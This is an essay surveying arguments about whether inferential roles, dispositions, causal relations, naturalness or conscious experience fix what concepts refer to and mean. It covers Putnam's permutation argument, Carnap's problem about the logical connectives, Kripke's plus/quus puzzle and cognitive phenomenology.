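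If some concepts already had fixed contents, those contents would help determine what the other concepts refer to. Suppose "faster than" can only mean faster than. On the shifted interpretation, "Bolt is faster than Powell" would then mean that Gatlin is faster than Bolt, which is false. Only the standard assignment of names would make all three sentences about speed true. The permutation argument therefore works only if we may reinterpret the predicates along with the names, and a theory that fixes a few contents in some other way is much less vulnerable to the argument.

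### What structure leaves out

The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made a similar point in 1928, and *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) credits him with anticipating Putnam's argument. Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of the relations between its parts but not which relations these are. Newman objected that this is to know almost nothing. If we pair the first of any three objects with the second, the first with the third, and the second with the third, these pairs form a relation with the pattern of "faster than". So anyone who claims only that some relation puts three things in order is claiming only that there are at least three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes its theory of the sprinters true of the numbers 3, 4 and 5 by letting "Bolt" refer to 3, "Gatlin" to 4 and "Powell" to 5,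 and reading "Jamaican" as "odd".

This is a problem for anyone who explains all of a thinker's concepts at once by their places in her total theory. Lewis had no objection to explaining a few words this way. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and the rest of his vocabulary already refer to things. If we explain every word this way, we have no words left that already refer to things. As Stalnaker explains, the content of the whole theory is then only that some individuals, properties and relations fit together in the way the theory requires. Unless we restrict what counts as a property, this is true of almost any world with enough things in it.

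Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagined a scientific theory that is ideal by every test we could apply. It is consistent, simple and elegant, and it fits all our observations. If the world contains enough things, there is an interpretation that makes this theory true, and Putnam could find nothing that would make another interpretation the intended one. It would then make no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false. Lewis pointed out that the argument works equally well for any consistent theory, however silly. According to Tim Button's summary in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that truth is a correspondence between our words and a world independent of our minds. He did not conclude that our word "cat" might refer to cherries.

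In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine used translation to argue for the indeterminacy of reference. A linguist studying an unknown language notices that its speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the same events would prompt the word if it referred to undetached parts of a rabbit or to brief stages in a rabbit's life, because these are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but he would need a translation of "is the same as" to ask the question. If the phrase he uses means "belongs to the same rabbit as", speakers will agree even if "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts.

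Quine thought nothing could settle the matter, because he held that linguistic meaning goes no further than overt behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* notes that many philosophers and linguists reject this premise. An inferentialist can reject it too, because she counts silent inferences towards meaning. But silent inferences would help only if they fitted one reading better than the others. We can make them fit the other readings by adjusting our interpretation of the thinker's concept of sameness, just as the linguist can adjust his translation of the phrase.

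### Carnap on "not" and "or"

Shifting the referents doesn't change the meanings of "not", "or" and "every", but Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that the standard rules of classical logic don't fix those meanings either. Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, set out his result in terms of valuations. A valuation assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is consistent with classical logic if it never makes the premises of a valid inference true and the conclusion false.

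One odd valuation makes every sentence true. It is trivially consistent with classical logic because no conclusion is false. Another makes every theorem (a sentence provable without premises) true and every other sentence false. It is consistent with classical logic because whatever follows from theorems is also a theorem. Neither "it is raining" nor "it is not raining" is a theorem, so both are false on this valuation, but "it is raining or it is not raining" is a theorem and so is true.

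| Sentence | Ordinary valuation, on a wet day | Everything true | Only theorems true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | true | true | false |
| It is not raining | false | true | false |
| It is raining or it is not raining | true | true | true |
| It is raining and it is not raining | false | true | false |

On the ordinary meaning of "not", a sentence and its negation never have the same truth value, but on both odd valuations they can. When only theorems are true, a sentence with "or" can also be true when both its parts are false. "And" keeps its usual truth conditions on both valuations, because its elimination rule lets us infer both P and Q from "P and Q". From "P or Q" we can infer only what follows from P and also from Q, so the rules don't require "P or Q" to be false when both its parts are.

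One repair, which Carnap himself suggested, is to allow inferences with several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if the premises are. We can then infer the pair of conclusions P, Q from "P or Q". This inference fails on the valuation that makes only theorems true, so that valuation is excluded. We can also infer an empty list of conclusions from P and "not P", which means that these premises are never true together and so excludes the valuation on which everything is true. But understanding a list of conclusions in this way apparently requires already understanding "or". The logician Alonzo Church called Carnap's repair "a concealed use of semantics".

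Another repair adds rules for denying sentences. From the denial of P and the denial of Q, we may infer the denial of "P or Q". On a valuation that makes only theorems true, it is correct to deny "it is raining" and to deny "it is not raining", but incorrect to deny the theorem "it is raining or it is not raining", so the rule excludes that valuation. The rule that lets us go from asserting P to denying "not P" excludes the valuation on which everything is true. Critics suspect that denying a sentence is just asserting its negation. Defenders answer that denying is something people do, as asserting is, and that neither needs a definition. This seems a fair answer for an inferentialist, who has to start from some practice.

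Bonnay and Westerståhl keep the ordinary rules but restrict the interpretations. They assume that at least one sentence is false, which excludes the valuation on which everything is true. They also assume that meaning is compositional, so the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts and the way they are combined. Suppose P and Q are both false. "P or Q" must then have the same truth value as "P or P", because the parts have the same values in both. Since P follows from "P or P" and P is false, "P or P" must be false, and so must "P or Q".

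Bonnay and Westerståhl argue that a language would be hard to learn if it were not compositional. That may be so, but a language can be compositional even if the truth value of a sentence depends on more than the truth values of its parts. For example, joining two true sentences with "because" may make a true sentence or a false one. Bonnay and Westerståhl accept that their learner must already know, or guess, what kinds of things expressions stand for. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem?*, object that someone who claims that our use of logical words determines their meaning arguably cannot make such assumptions.

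*Categoricity by convention* (Murzi and Topey 2021) argues that the ordinary rules are enough if we are stricter about what it takes to respect them. Consider proof by cases. If R follows from P, and R also follows from Q, then R follows from "P or Q". We can test this rule within a single valuation by counting a step as good unless it goes from truth to falsehood. Suppose the valuation makes only theorems true. Let P be "it is raining", Q "it is not raining" and R "the moon is made of cheese". The steps from P to R and from Q to R are good, since P and Q are both false. But the step from "P or Q" to R is bad, because "P or Q" is a theorem and so true, while R is false. The valuation therefore breaks the rule. Of the four repairs, this one fits inferentialism best, because it doesn't need a new kind of inference or a principle from outside the practice.

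"Every" raises the problem again, because the ordinary rules allow it to mean "every member of a certain group". Suppose the group contains only Bolt and Powell, who are both tall, and the language has no name for Gatlin. Then "everything is tall" is true whatever Gatlin's height, and the rules never lead us to a false conclusion about him by name. Murzi and Topey reply that people are disposed to keep following the rule for "every" however their vocabulary grows. If somebody introduced a name for Gatlin and he turned out to be short, the rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood, so "every" must have covered him all along. They use this idea to argue that our inferences fix the interpretation of arithmetic "up to isomorphism", which means that they fix the pattern of the numbers but not which objects occupy it. We could therefore still swap the referents of "5" and "125". A philosopher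 who thinks that numbers are only places in a pattern may not mind this, but nobody thinks that cats are only places in a pattern.

### Causes and natural properties

The obvious reply to the permutation argument is that "Bolt" refers to Bolt because Bolt, not Gatlin, typically causes people to use the name. Putnam answered that how the word "causes" refers to anything is just as puzzling as how "cat" does. If we add the sentence "words refer to what causes them" to our theory, we can shift the referents of its words along with those of all the others. As Lewis puts it, Putnam treats any proposed constraint on reference as just more theory.

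Lewis replies that the constraint requires words to actually stand in the right causal relations to things, not that our statements about causation come out true. Stalnaker finds this wholly persuasive, and adds that the person we are interpreting need not have heard of the constraint. This seems right, since a small child's word "dog" could refer to dogs because of what causes her to use it, although she has no views about reference. Lewis admits that his reply will never win an argument under Putnam's rules, because Putnam can question the reference of whatever words his opponent uses. But an account of reference can be correct even if nobody can defend it under those rules.

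If Putnam's answer worked against causal theories, it would also work against the view that experience fixes reference, since the word "experience" is as easy to reinterpret as "causes". Lewis made a similar point about the mysterious powers of grasping objects that Putnam exempted from his argument, asking why it should be better to catch the cat Nana in our "noetic rays" than to hold her in our hands. A philosopher who thinks experience fixes reference therefore has to side with Lewis here and cannot use Putnam's answer against causal theories.

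Causal constraints also have limits. A passing rabbit, its undetached parts and its momentary stages are all involved in causing someone to say "gavagai", so it is hard to single out one as the relevant cause. Numbers cause nothing, so causal constraints can't rule out a reinterpretation that permutes only the numbers and leaves reference to physical things unchanged. And the causal reply defends inferentialism only if roles are long-armed, as Harman's are.

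Lewis preferred to look for a constraint in the things referred to. Following a suggestion by G. H. Merrill, he proposed that some classes are more eligible than others to be a word's referent, because their members really resemble one another. Silver things form a better class than metal things, metal things a better class than green things, and all of these are far better than the countless classes whose members have nothing else in common. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making a thinker's theory true and giving her words eligible referents. On this view, "cat" refers to cats and not to a jumble of cherries and quarks, even if both readings would make everything she believes true.

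Lewis thought the most eligible properties are the basic ones of physics, such as mass and charge. He ranked other properties by the length of the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these. The chain for cats is long, but the chain for a random jumble is far longer. We cannot write out such definitions, so for most words we have to take the ranking on trust. It is also unclear how definitions in terms of mass and charge would rank functions on numbers, although the function that results from swapping 5 and 125 looks less natural than addition. Lewis also conceded in a footnote that rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His constraint therefore excludes the wild alternatives much more convincingly than it excludes Quine's. Lewis thought a sensible realist could accept some indeterminacy, and in everyday life it would make no difference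 whether our neighbours were talking about rabbits or rabbit stages.

If naturalness helps fix content, then content depends partly on real similarities in the world, which are not part of a concept's role or of anyone's experience. Lewis concluded that "Referring isn't just something we do". This counts against pure inferentialism, but it doesn't support the view that consciousness is what's missing.

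### Does reference need fixing?

An inferentialist can also decline to join the search. On Horwich's minimal view of truth and reference, "'Bolt' refers to Bolt" is trivial, and anyone who claims that "Bolt" refers to Gatlin is simply wrong. This deals with the speaker's own words. To say what another person's words refer to, the minimalist must first translate them, which she can do by matching roles. If the other person's network of concepts has no symmetries and resembles hers closely enough, only one of his words will have the role that "Bolt" has for her. She therefore needs roles only to distinguish concepts from one another, which they can do even if the permutation argument is sound. She has less to offer when a thinker's concepts match none of ours, because she then has no words for what they refer to. She also has to give up an explanation that Putnam found attractive, that using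 language helps people get what they want because their words correspond to things around them.

Putnam's own response, which he took from Dummett, was to explain understanding in terms of evidence. On this view, understanding "I see a cow" means knowing what would verify it, not grasping a relation between "cow" and certain animals, so the question of which relation is the right one never arises. But the view has difficulty making sense of truths that nobody could ever verify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the number of dinosaurs that have ever lived. Most people think it obvious that this number is either odd or even, but Dummett's followers would say that we have no grounds for asserting this, because nobody will ever be able to find out which it is.

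## Do finite dispositions settle what a concept means in every case?

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. (For anyone who has, we can pick a larger number, since nobody has added them all.) She works out 68 plus 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* defines x quus y as x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. The sceptic tells her that if she wants to keep using the word as she did before, she should answer 5. Unlike Putnam's permutations, reading "plus" as quus changes the right answers to some sums.

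Kripke called the suggestion wild, but it involves no contradiction, so if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic doesn't question her memory and lets her appeal to any fact about her mind or behaviour. If she still can't find one that makes "plus" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. Kripke asks about her past meaning only so that she and the sceptic can take their present words for granted while they argue. But if nothing fixed what she meant in the past, the same is true of what she means now.

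Her past answers fit both functions, so they don't settle which one she meant. She might say that she learned a general method, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless she made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case she must say 5. Any instruction she gives for interpreting "count" contains further words, and the sceptic can reinterpret those too.

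Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. Its conclusion is that nobody ever means anything, which he found intolerable. In *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, Boghossian (2015) argues for a weaker conclusion, that if only natural facts fix what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Even this is a problem for a role theorist, who wants roles to single out addition.

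Dispositions look like the most promising natural facts for fixing meaning. The woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her for the sum of 68 and 57, so she did not mean quus as Kripke first defined it. An inferential role like the one Block described is a pattern of such dispositions. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, counts causal theories as dispositional too, because they explain the meaning of "horse" by what a speaker is disposed to apply it to. Kripke objected that a person's dispositions are finite, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they concern what she will say rather than what she should say.

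### Numbers too long to add

Some numbers are so long that she would die of old age before the questioner finished reading them out. Boghossian calls these numbers inaccessible, and he calls a function quus-like if it agrees with addition up to some inaccessible number and differs from it after that. There are infinitely many such functions. Her dispositions fit all of them equally well, since she has no disposition to answer the questions on which they disagree. Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, thinks this is the main difficulty that Kripke's problem raises for physicalists. (Galen Strawson's answer is that experience just can make a thought determinate.)

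Simon Blackburn replied that finite things can have infinite dispositions. A glass is disposed to break if we strike it at any of infinitely many angles, and it would break if we struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it will never get there. But the glass would need no new powers to break there, whereas the woman would need a very different kind of brain to take in an inaccessible number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that this brain would have to be the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she could become world champion with the brain she has.

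One might say instead that she would give the sum under ideal conditions, with enough time and enough extra brain. Kripke asked how anybody could know this, since the extra brain matter might drive her mad or make her follow a quus-like rule. Jerry Fodor thought Kripke was asking for too much. Physicists know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, without knowing everything else that would be true if gases were ideal. Boghossian agreed with Fodor in 1989, though he noted that not every idealisation is legitimate. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this doesn't give the tortoise the ability to overtake hares. At the time he thought Kripke had to show that enlarging a person's brain was equally illegitimate, but in the 2015 paper he argues for this himself.

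Kripke had a further suspicion about ideal conditions, which seems to me-too easily overlooked in the comparison with gases.

 

Kripke thought that people who appeal to idealised dispositions to add are imagining a woman who is given the means to carry out her intentions, however large the numbers are. She would then give the sum, but only if she had intended to add. There are many ways to enlarge a brain, and we can't pick out the ones that preserve what she meant until something has settled what she meant.

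Other defenders distinguish having a disposition from what would happen if somebody tested it. David Lewis imagined a sorcerer who would make a glass unbreakable the moment anyone dropped it. The glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if dropped. C. B. Martin and John Heil concluded that the woman may be disposed to add inaccessible numbers even though she would never produce an answer. Boghossian, following Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, replies that the sorcerer interferes from outside, whereas the woman's own limits prevent her from adding such numbers.

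### A hundred sums and a rule for carrying

Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we look at the steps of a calculation instead of its result. *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) describes the proposal. A person may have a simple disposition to answer 5 when asked for 2 plus 3. She probably has no such direct response to 1,091 plus 2,906, but she has a complex disposition to reach 3,997 by working through the columns. If the numbers were large enough, she would die before finishing. According to Warren, she still has a composite disposition to give the sum, which consists of her dispositions to carry out each step.

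For example, to add in columns she needs only the hundred sums of two single digits, from 0 plus 0 to 9 plus 9, and a rule for carrying. If a column comes to ten or more, she writes the last digit and carries 1 to the next column on the left. She works out 68 plus 57 like this.

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Write | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 and 7 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
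| Tens | 6 and 5 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A column can total at most 19 (9 plus 9 plus a carried 1), so she never has to carry more than 1. A column with two digits therefore has only 200 possible cases, since there are a hundred pairs of digits, each with or without a carried 1. Someone who responds correctly to all of these has what she needs to add numbers of any length. She will never reach the last column of a sum with a trillion columns, but if she were given that column and the digit carried into it, she would know what to write.

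This is better than imagining a larger brain, because she can already do every step. It also deals with the slips anyone would make in a long calculation. If she makes one mistake in every 10,000 columns, she would make about a hundred in a sum with a million columns, and her final answer would almost certainly be wrong. But at each column she is far more likely to write the correct digit than any other, and the composite disposition depends on what she would do at each column.

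The sceptic can try to reinterpret the carrying rule. Perhaps by "carry" she has always meant "quarry", which is to carry the 1 up to a certain column and drop it from then on. If she kept the 1 carried from the units column but dropped the next one, adding 68 and 57 would give 25. The sceptic puts the cut-off so far to the left that she will never reach it, so everything she has ever done with a carried 1 fits both rules.

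Warren has a good reply to this. He is relying on what she would do with the digits in front of her, not on an instruction that contains the word "carry" and needs interpreting. If we cut a single column out of the middle of an enormous sum and gave it to her, she would treat it like any other. To quarry, she would have to keep track of how far to the left she was, and she has no tendency to do so.

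But the sceptic can accept every step and still question how the steps add up to an answer. A person will never write out the whole result of a sum with a trillion columns. The theorist joins the steps together and calls the result the answer she is disposed to give. The sceptic can propose joining them differently, so that the digits count as her answer if there are fewer columns than some cut-off, and otherwise her answer is 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to Blackburn's appeal to repeating the procedures a person is disposed to use. Using a procedure is already following a rule, and the sceptic has asked what makes it the case that she follows one rule rather than another.

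Warren could answer that the steps are already connected, because the 1 that the adder carries from one column is part of what she responds to in the next. This explains how the steps produce a row of digits, but not which number the row refers to. Each place in a numeral is worth ten times the place to its right, and her dispositions to read numerals that way stop at some length, as her dispositions to add do. The sceptic can accept that she writes the right digits and still say that rows beyond a certain length all refer to 5. (Chalmers tries to fix the numbers themselves by starting from the concept of successor, the next number after a given one.) The step proposal therefore greatly reduces the problem of finitude, but solves it only if there is one right way to go on repeating a step.

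### Going on in the same way

Lewis thought that the woman intends to add rather than quadd. On his view, adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, quadding means doing something different, and nothing in her amounts to an intention to treat big numbers differently. His notion of naturalness is supposed to justify calling addition "the same", because quaddition is less natural in that its definition needs an extra "or".

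Column addition makes this more plausible. A person who quarried would need everything an adder needs, plus a way of counting columns and a special response at the cut-off. The woman has no column counter. The sceptic may say that carrying would need an exception if we took quarrying as basic, but this is a point about descriptions. Lewis still has to assume that naturalness extends to functions on numbers. Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that it does.

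Kripke also rejected an appeal to simplicity. We can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses about what someone meant only if we already understand what would make either of them true. He added that a speaker doesn't find out what she means by looking for the simplest explanation of her past answers. She just knows that 125 fits what she means. The first point is a fair objection to someone who treats simplicity only as evidence. Lewis, however, makes naturalness part of what fixes meaning, and facts can fix what she means even if she doesn't use them to find it out. But he doesn't explain why we should trust her more about what she means than about which functions are natural.

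### Mistakes

The problem of mistakes arises even with small numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who regularly answers 28 when asked for 19 plus 19. She adds 9 and 9, writes 8, forgets to carry the 1, and adds 1 and 1. Her answers exactly fit a different function, addition without carrying. So if her dispositions fix what she means, 28 is the correct answer to the question as she understands it, whereas we want to say that she means addition and gets it wrong. Warren's step proposal doesn't help, because her dispositions at each step also leave out the carrying.

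Kripke and Boghossian object to repairing the dispositional account by counting only the answers that people give in good conditions, when they are rested, sober and undisturbed. Kripke replies that some people forget to carry even then. Boghossian adds that good conditions vary from one kind of creature to another. Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug of the *Star Wars* films, might do arithmetic best in a noisy room after a sleepless night. If meaning addition were just a matter of giving sums in the conditions that suit humans, Jabba could not mean addition, which is implausible. This counts against identifying meaning addition with one particular disposition but, as Boghossian accepts, not against the weaker claim that people with all the same dispositions must mean the same.

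Boghossian's earlier objection to ideal conditions was that belief is holistic, so what we come to believe on any occasion depends on what else we believe. Consider a programmer who answers 72 when asked for 57 plus 13, because she believes that the numbers are in base eight. She means addition by "plus", and she is rested and sober. To rule out her answer, we must specify conditions in which she doesn't have this belief or any other that could lead her to a wrong answer. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Reconciling semantic dispositionalism with semantic holism*, finds two objections here. The list of beliefs to exclude may be endless, and we cannot draw it up without mentioning what the beliefs are about, which the theory was meant to explain.

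Podlaskowski answers that a concept's content depends on a network of dispositions, not on a single one. In one of his examples, a woman finds magpie droppings and concludes that there are magpies about. Her dispositions to draw this inference and to recognise a magpie on sight involve the same mental symbol, and we can describe how one disposition affects the other without saying what the symbol means. In the same way, we could describe the programmer's belief about base eight by its connections with her other states.

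I think this is a good answer to the charge of circularity as far as describing the network goes, but it doesn't show which connections are sources of error.

 

The programmer's mistaken belief about the base is as much a part of the network as her knowledge that 7 plus 3 is 10. Podlaskowski says that each disposition counts only as it manifests under appropriate conditions, but he takes no position on what those conditions are, so his answer works only if someone else can specify them.

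Warren argues that a disposition helps determine what a person means only if it passes three tests. Conditions must be normal, with nothing inside or outside the person interfering with her thinking. She must give the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations. And her answer must be stable, so that the share of other answers approaches zero as she keeps checking. The woman with the bill may sometimes say 115, but if she keeps checking she will nearly always say 125. The tests rule out ordinary slips without mentioning addition or any other content.

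The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone could pass these tests by giving the sums while meaning a quus-like function and miscalculating it every time. Warren would deny that this is possible, because on his account meaning addition consists in passing the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* anticipates this reply and asks how Warren could have chosen the right conditions without already knowing that the person means addition. This objection seems weaker, because a theorist may use clear cases to find the conditions as long as the finished account doesn't mention those cases.

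Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, objects to the tests. Oxygen affects how thinking goes, but it doesn't interfere with thinking. To explain why it doesn't, Warren appeals to the conditions in which our cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. He thus borrows from teleological theories, and his account no longer relies on roles alone to fix what concepts mean.

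Berg also describes "temporal quadding", which is to quadd on every prime-numbered attempt and add on the rest. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, making up 25% of the first 100 whole numbers but less than 8% of the first million. So if a person gives the sum on every attempt, the share of her answers that conflict with temporal quadding approaches zero, and the stability test can't exclude it. Warren could reply that a function on two numbers has to give the same result for the same two numbers on every attempt, and temporal quadding doesn't. This is reasonable, but it restricts in advance what "plus" could mean, much as Lewis does.

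Smith is a harder case. If she still gets 28 when sober and rested, however often she checks, then on Warren's account she doesn't mean addition. One could accept this for an isolated person who never corrects herself, but it is much less plausible for a pupil who would take back her answer if somebody counted out two piles of 19 coins. We could include her readiness to accept correction among her dispositions, but she might also give way to a confident teacher who was wrong. To say which corrections count, we need either the standards of a community or some independent notion of a good reason.

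### What she will say and what she should say

Even if the woman's dispositions matched addition exactly, Kripke would have objected that they show only that she *will* answer 125, whereas if she means addition, she *should*. Many philosophers took him to mean that a word's meaning puts us under an obligation whatever we want. Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in this sense, and points out that even if it were, meaning addition could still be the same thing as having a certain disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in its promoting happiness without holding that the word "good" means "promotes happiness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had meant only that she should answer 125 if she wants to be faithful to what she meant.

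A dispositionalist can accept the conditional "should". If a speaker's dispositions make "plus" refer to addition, then "68 plus 57 is 125" is true, and she should say it if she wants to tell the truth. Read this way, the objection raises no problem beyond those of finitude and error.

Boghossian thinks Kripke nevertheless came close to an important objection. If someone means addition by "plus", this explains why she is disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. Nothing can explain itself, so her meaning addition can't be that disposition. Warren's steps suggest a reply, since her dispositions to add single digits and to carry are different from her disposition to answer 125, and they explain it. But her meaning addition also seems to explain why she carries, and it isn't obvious what further disposition could explain that.

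Guardo raises a question that remains even if Warren's tests give the right result for every word. The woman may now be disposed both to answer 125 when sober and to answer 5 after taking LSD. Guardo asks why the first disposition should fix what she means, rather than the second. The dispositionalist can't say that the sober answer is the correct one, because her meaning is supposed to determine which answers are correct. Calling the sober conditions ideal or normal doesn't help either, unless we can say why meaning should depend on them. Guardo compares this with claims in neuroscience about where the brain stores general knowledge. Researchers who say it is stored in the neocortex can point to brain scans and to patients with injuries there, and sketch how the neocortex might store it.

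An interpretivist can give Guardo a fuller reply than a pure dispositionalist can, because Lewis's principle of Charity favours treating a speaker's answers on LSD, rather than her sober ones, as the mistakes. But Charity is a constraint on how we interpret her, not one of her dispositions.

Guardo's own solution is to give up the idea that what a speaker means by a word fixes its correct uses. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* explains meaning by agreement between different people's dispositions, or by the stability of one person's dispositions if she lives alone. On this account, people can communicate perfectly well because they agree about 68 plus 57 and every other sum that any of them will ever do. But no fact about what they mean makes 125 the correct answer and 5 a mistake.

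## Does conscious experience settle what roles leave open?

Anyone who rejects Guardo's conclusion but thinks that the woman's dispositions fit too many functions needs some further fact about her. Several philosophers have proposed that this fact is what it is like for her to think about addition. Horgan and Tienson (2002) use the term "phenomenal intentionality" for the aboutness that a mental state has because of what it is like to be in it.

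They oppose "separatism", the view that sensations have a feel but are not about anything, while beliefs are about things but have no feel. They point out that we see the red of a pen as belonging to the pen, and that we feel a pain as being somewhere in the body, which is how an amputee can feel one in a missing limb. The claim about beliefs matters more for concepts. Someone could accept the point about sights and pains and still doubt that a thought about addition or democracy has any feel.

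The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these views by strength. The weakest is only that some mental states have phenomenal intentionality, which many philosophers accept for perception. The usual version adds that all other mental states get their content at least partly from those states. On the strongest version, which few people hold, mental states have no content other than phenomenal intentionality.

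### The argument from determinacy

George Graham, Horgan and Tienson have argued in several places that only experience can make what we mean determinate. Pautz, who rejects the argument, sets it out in steps, which come to this:

1. There are, in general, determinate facts about what we believe and mean.
2. The physical facts do not fix them, and these include facts about causes, dispositions and functional roles.
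3. If the physical facts do not fix them, only the experience of thinking could, and this must be an experience over and above sights, sounds, feelings and images.
4. So there are determinate facts about what we believe and mean only if the experience of thinking fixes them.
5. So the experience of thinking fixes what we believe and mean.

The fourth step follows from the second and third, and the conclusion from the first and fourth. In accepting the second premise, Graham, Horgan and Tienson concede most of what Quine and Kripke's sceptic argued for. According to this premise, a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth still could not tell whether we think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. Quine inferred that there is nothing more to know, but Graham, Horgan and Tienson find it obvious that there is, and infer that the Martian is missing something.

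They recognise that this may commit them to dualism. If the physical facts don't determine what the woman means but her experience does, then the physical facts don't determine her experience either. Two physically identical women could then differ in what they experience and therefore in what they mean, which Lewis's minimal materialism rules out. A materialist who is sure that we mean determinate things will reject the second premise.

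### Hearing a sentence two ways

The third premise requires what philosophers call cognitive phenomenology, a supposed experience of thinking a particular thought. Horgan and Tienson try to produce such an experience in the reader with example sentences. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be about guests or about going to see people, and they claim that hearing it each way is a different experience, although the sound is the same. "Time flies" can be a proverb or an order to time insects in a race. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like nonsense until one remembers that "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow". The sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow themselves follow dogs.

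Horgan and Tienson also claim that, in Quine's example, thinking that rabbits have tails is a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". An obvious reply is that the experiences differ because the second thought runs a longer sentence through the thinker's head. Horgan and Tienson answer that people often think without words. For example, someone working in a garage, deep in conversation about philosophy, reaches for a tool that is out of sight in a cabinet. She thinks that the tool is there, and there is something it is like to think so, but she doesn't say it to herself.

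Even if such an experience exists, it might not be specific enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which every thought comes with the same general feeling of understanding or of confusion. This feeling would belong to thought alone, but it couldn't distinguish one thought from another. To fix content, the experience must differ whenever the content does. Uriah Kriegel argues that it does. In his example, two languages happen to share a string of words that reports a distant war in one and tells a children's bedtime story in the other. Speakers of the two languages read the same page but have different experiences.

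Opponents agree that the experiences differ but attribute the difference to imagery and emotion, since a war report may bring dread and pictures of ruins. Angela Mendelovici has proposed a case that holds these constant. A chiliagon has a thousand sides and a megagon has a million, and both look like circles. Suppose somebody wrongly calls chiliagons "megagons". When she looks at a chiliagon and you look at a megagon, you both have much the same picture and the same word in mind, so any remaining difference in experience should come from the thought. But people who doubt that there is an experience of thinking will say they find no remaining difference, and it is hard to see how to persuade them otherwise.

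Robert Wilson reported an experiment on himself in which he thought that George Bush was president while picturing one of Bush's televised speeches. After doodling and walking around the room, he had the same thought again, but with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" about the experience. This counts against the claim that thinking a given content always feels the same. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that each experience of thinking fixes one content, because several different experiences might fix the same content.

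Pautz has a test that is more worrying for anyone interested in addition. Someone reads a series of mathematical sentences that starts with "2 is greater than 1" and "2 + 2 = 4" and goes on to huge numbers and advanced functions, all of which they could explain if asked. Nobody is likely to say that reading the last sentence includes an experience of grasping its exact content, because reading it would have felt the same if it had meant something slightly different. So the supposed experiences of grasping must have stopped at some point, but the reader can't tell by introspection where, even roughly. Yet experience would have to distinguish addition from the quus-like functions for inaccessibly large numbers, where introspection reveals least.

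Pautz also explains why meaning might seem to be present in experience. When you walk into a room and see old friends, you seem to experience who they are. Yet somebody could have the same sights and sense of familiarity without any idea who they were. You overlook this possibility because the facts about your friends come to mind as soon as you want them, and so do the meanings of familiar words.

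### What the experience is supposed to do

Defenders of cognitive phenomenology make different claims for it. Galen Strawson calls it "understanding-experience" and illustrates it with two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom knows the language. He says that if God looked into his mind and also knew his causal surroundings, God would know what he was thinking about. For a thought about the number 2, according to Strawson, God would not need to know the surroundings.

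Charles Siewert makes a more limited claim, that experience fully determines one part of what we think. His best examples are sudden realisations. You reach into your pocket for the door key, find nothing, and fear that you have locked yourself out, all before any words or pictures come to mind. Such cases may show that thinking involves more than inner speech, but they are weaker evidence that the extra element is precise enough to distinguish addition from a similar function.

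Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, goes furthest, holding that the content of a thought is itself a type of experience and that to think the thought is to have an experience of that type. Two people can share a thought by each having an experience of the same type, just as they can experience the same taste. Pitt argues from the fact that we can often tell what we are thinking directly, without working it out from our behaviour. He holds that we could do this only if the content itself were present in consciousness, and that whatever is present in consciousness is present as experience. Experiencing the words would not be enough, because one can say a sentence to oneself without understanding it.

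Joseph Levine replies that a person might come to represent, without inference, that she is having a certain thought. Pautz adds that we might be directly aware of our thoughts even if they were not experiences. He imagines counterparts who share all our sensations and dispositions but have no experience of thinking. One of them sees a tomato, feels hungry, says to himself that food would be good, and agrees at once that he wants food. It would be odd to deny that he knows what he wants.

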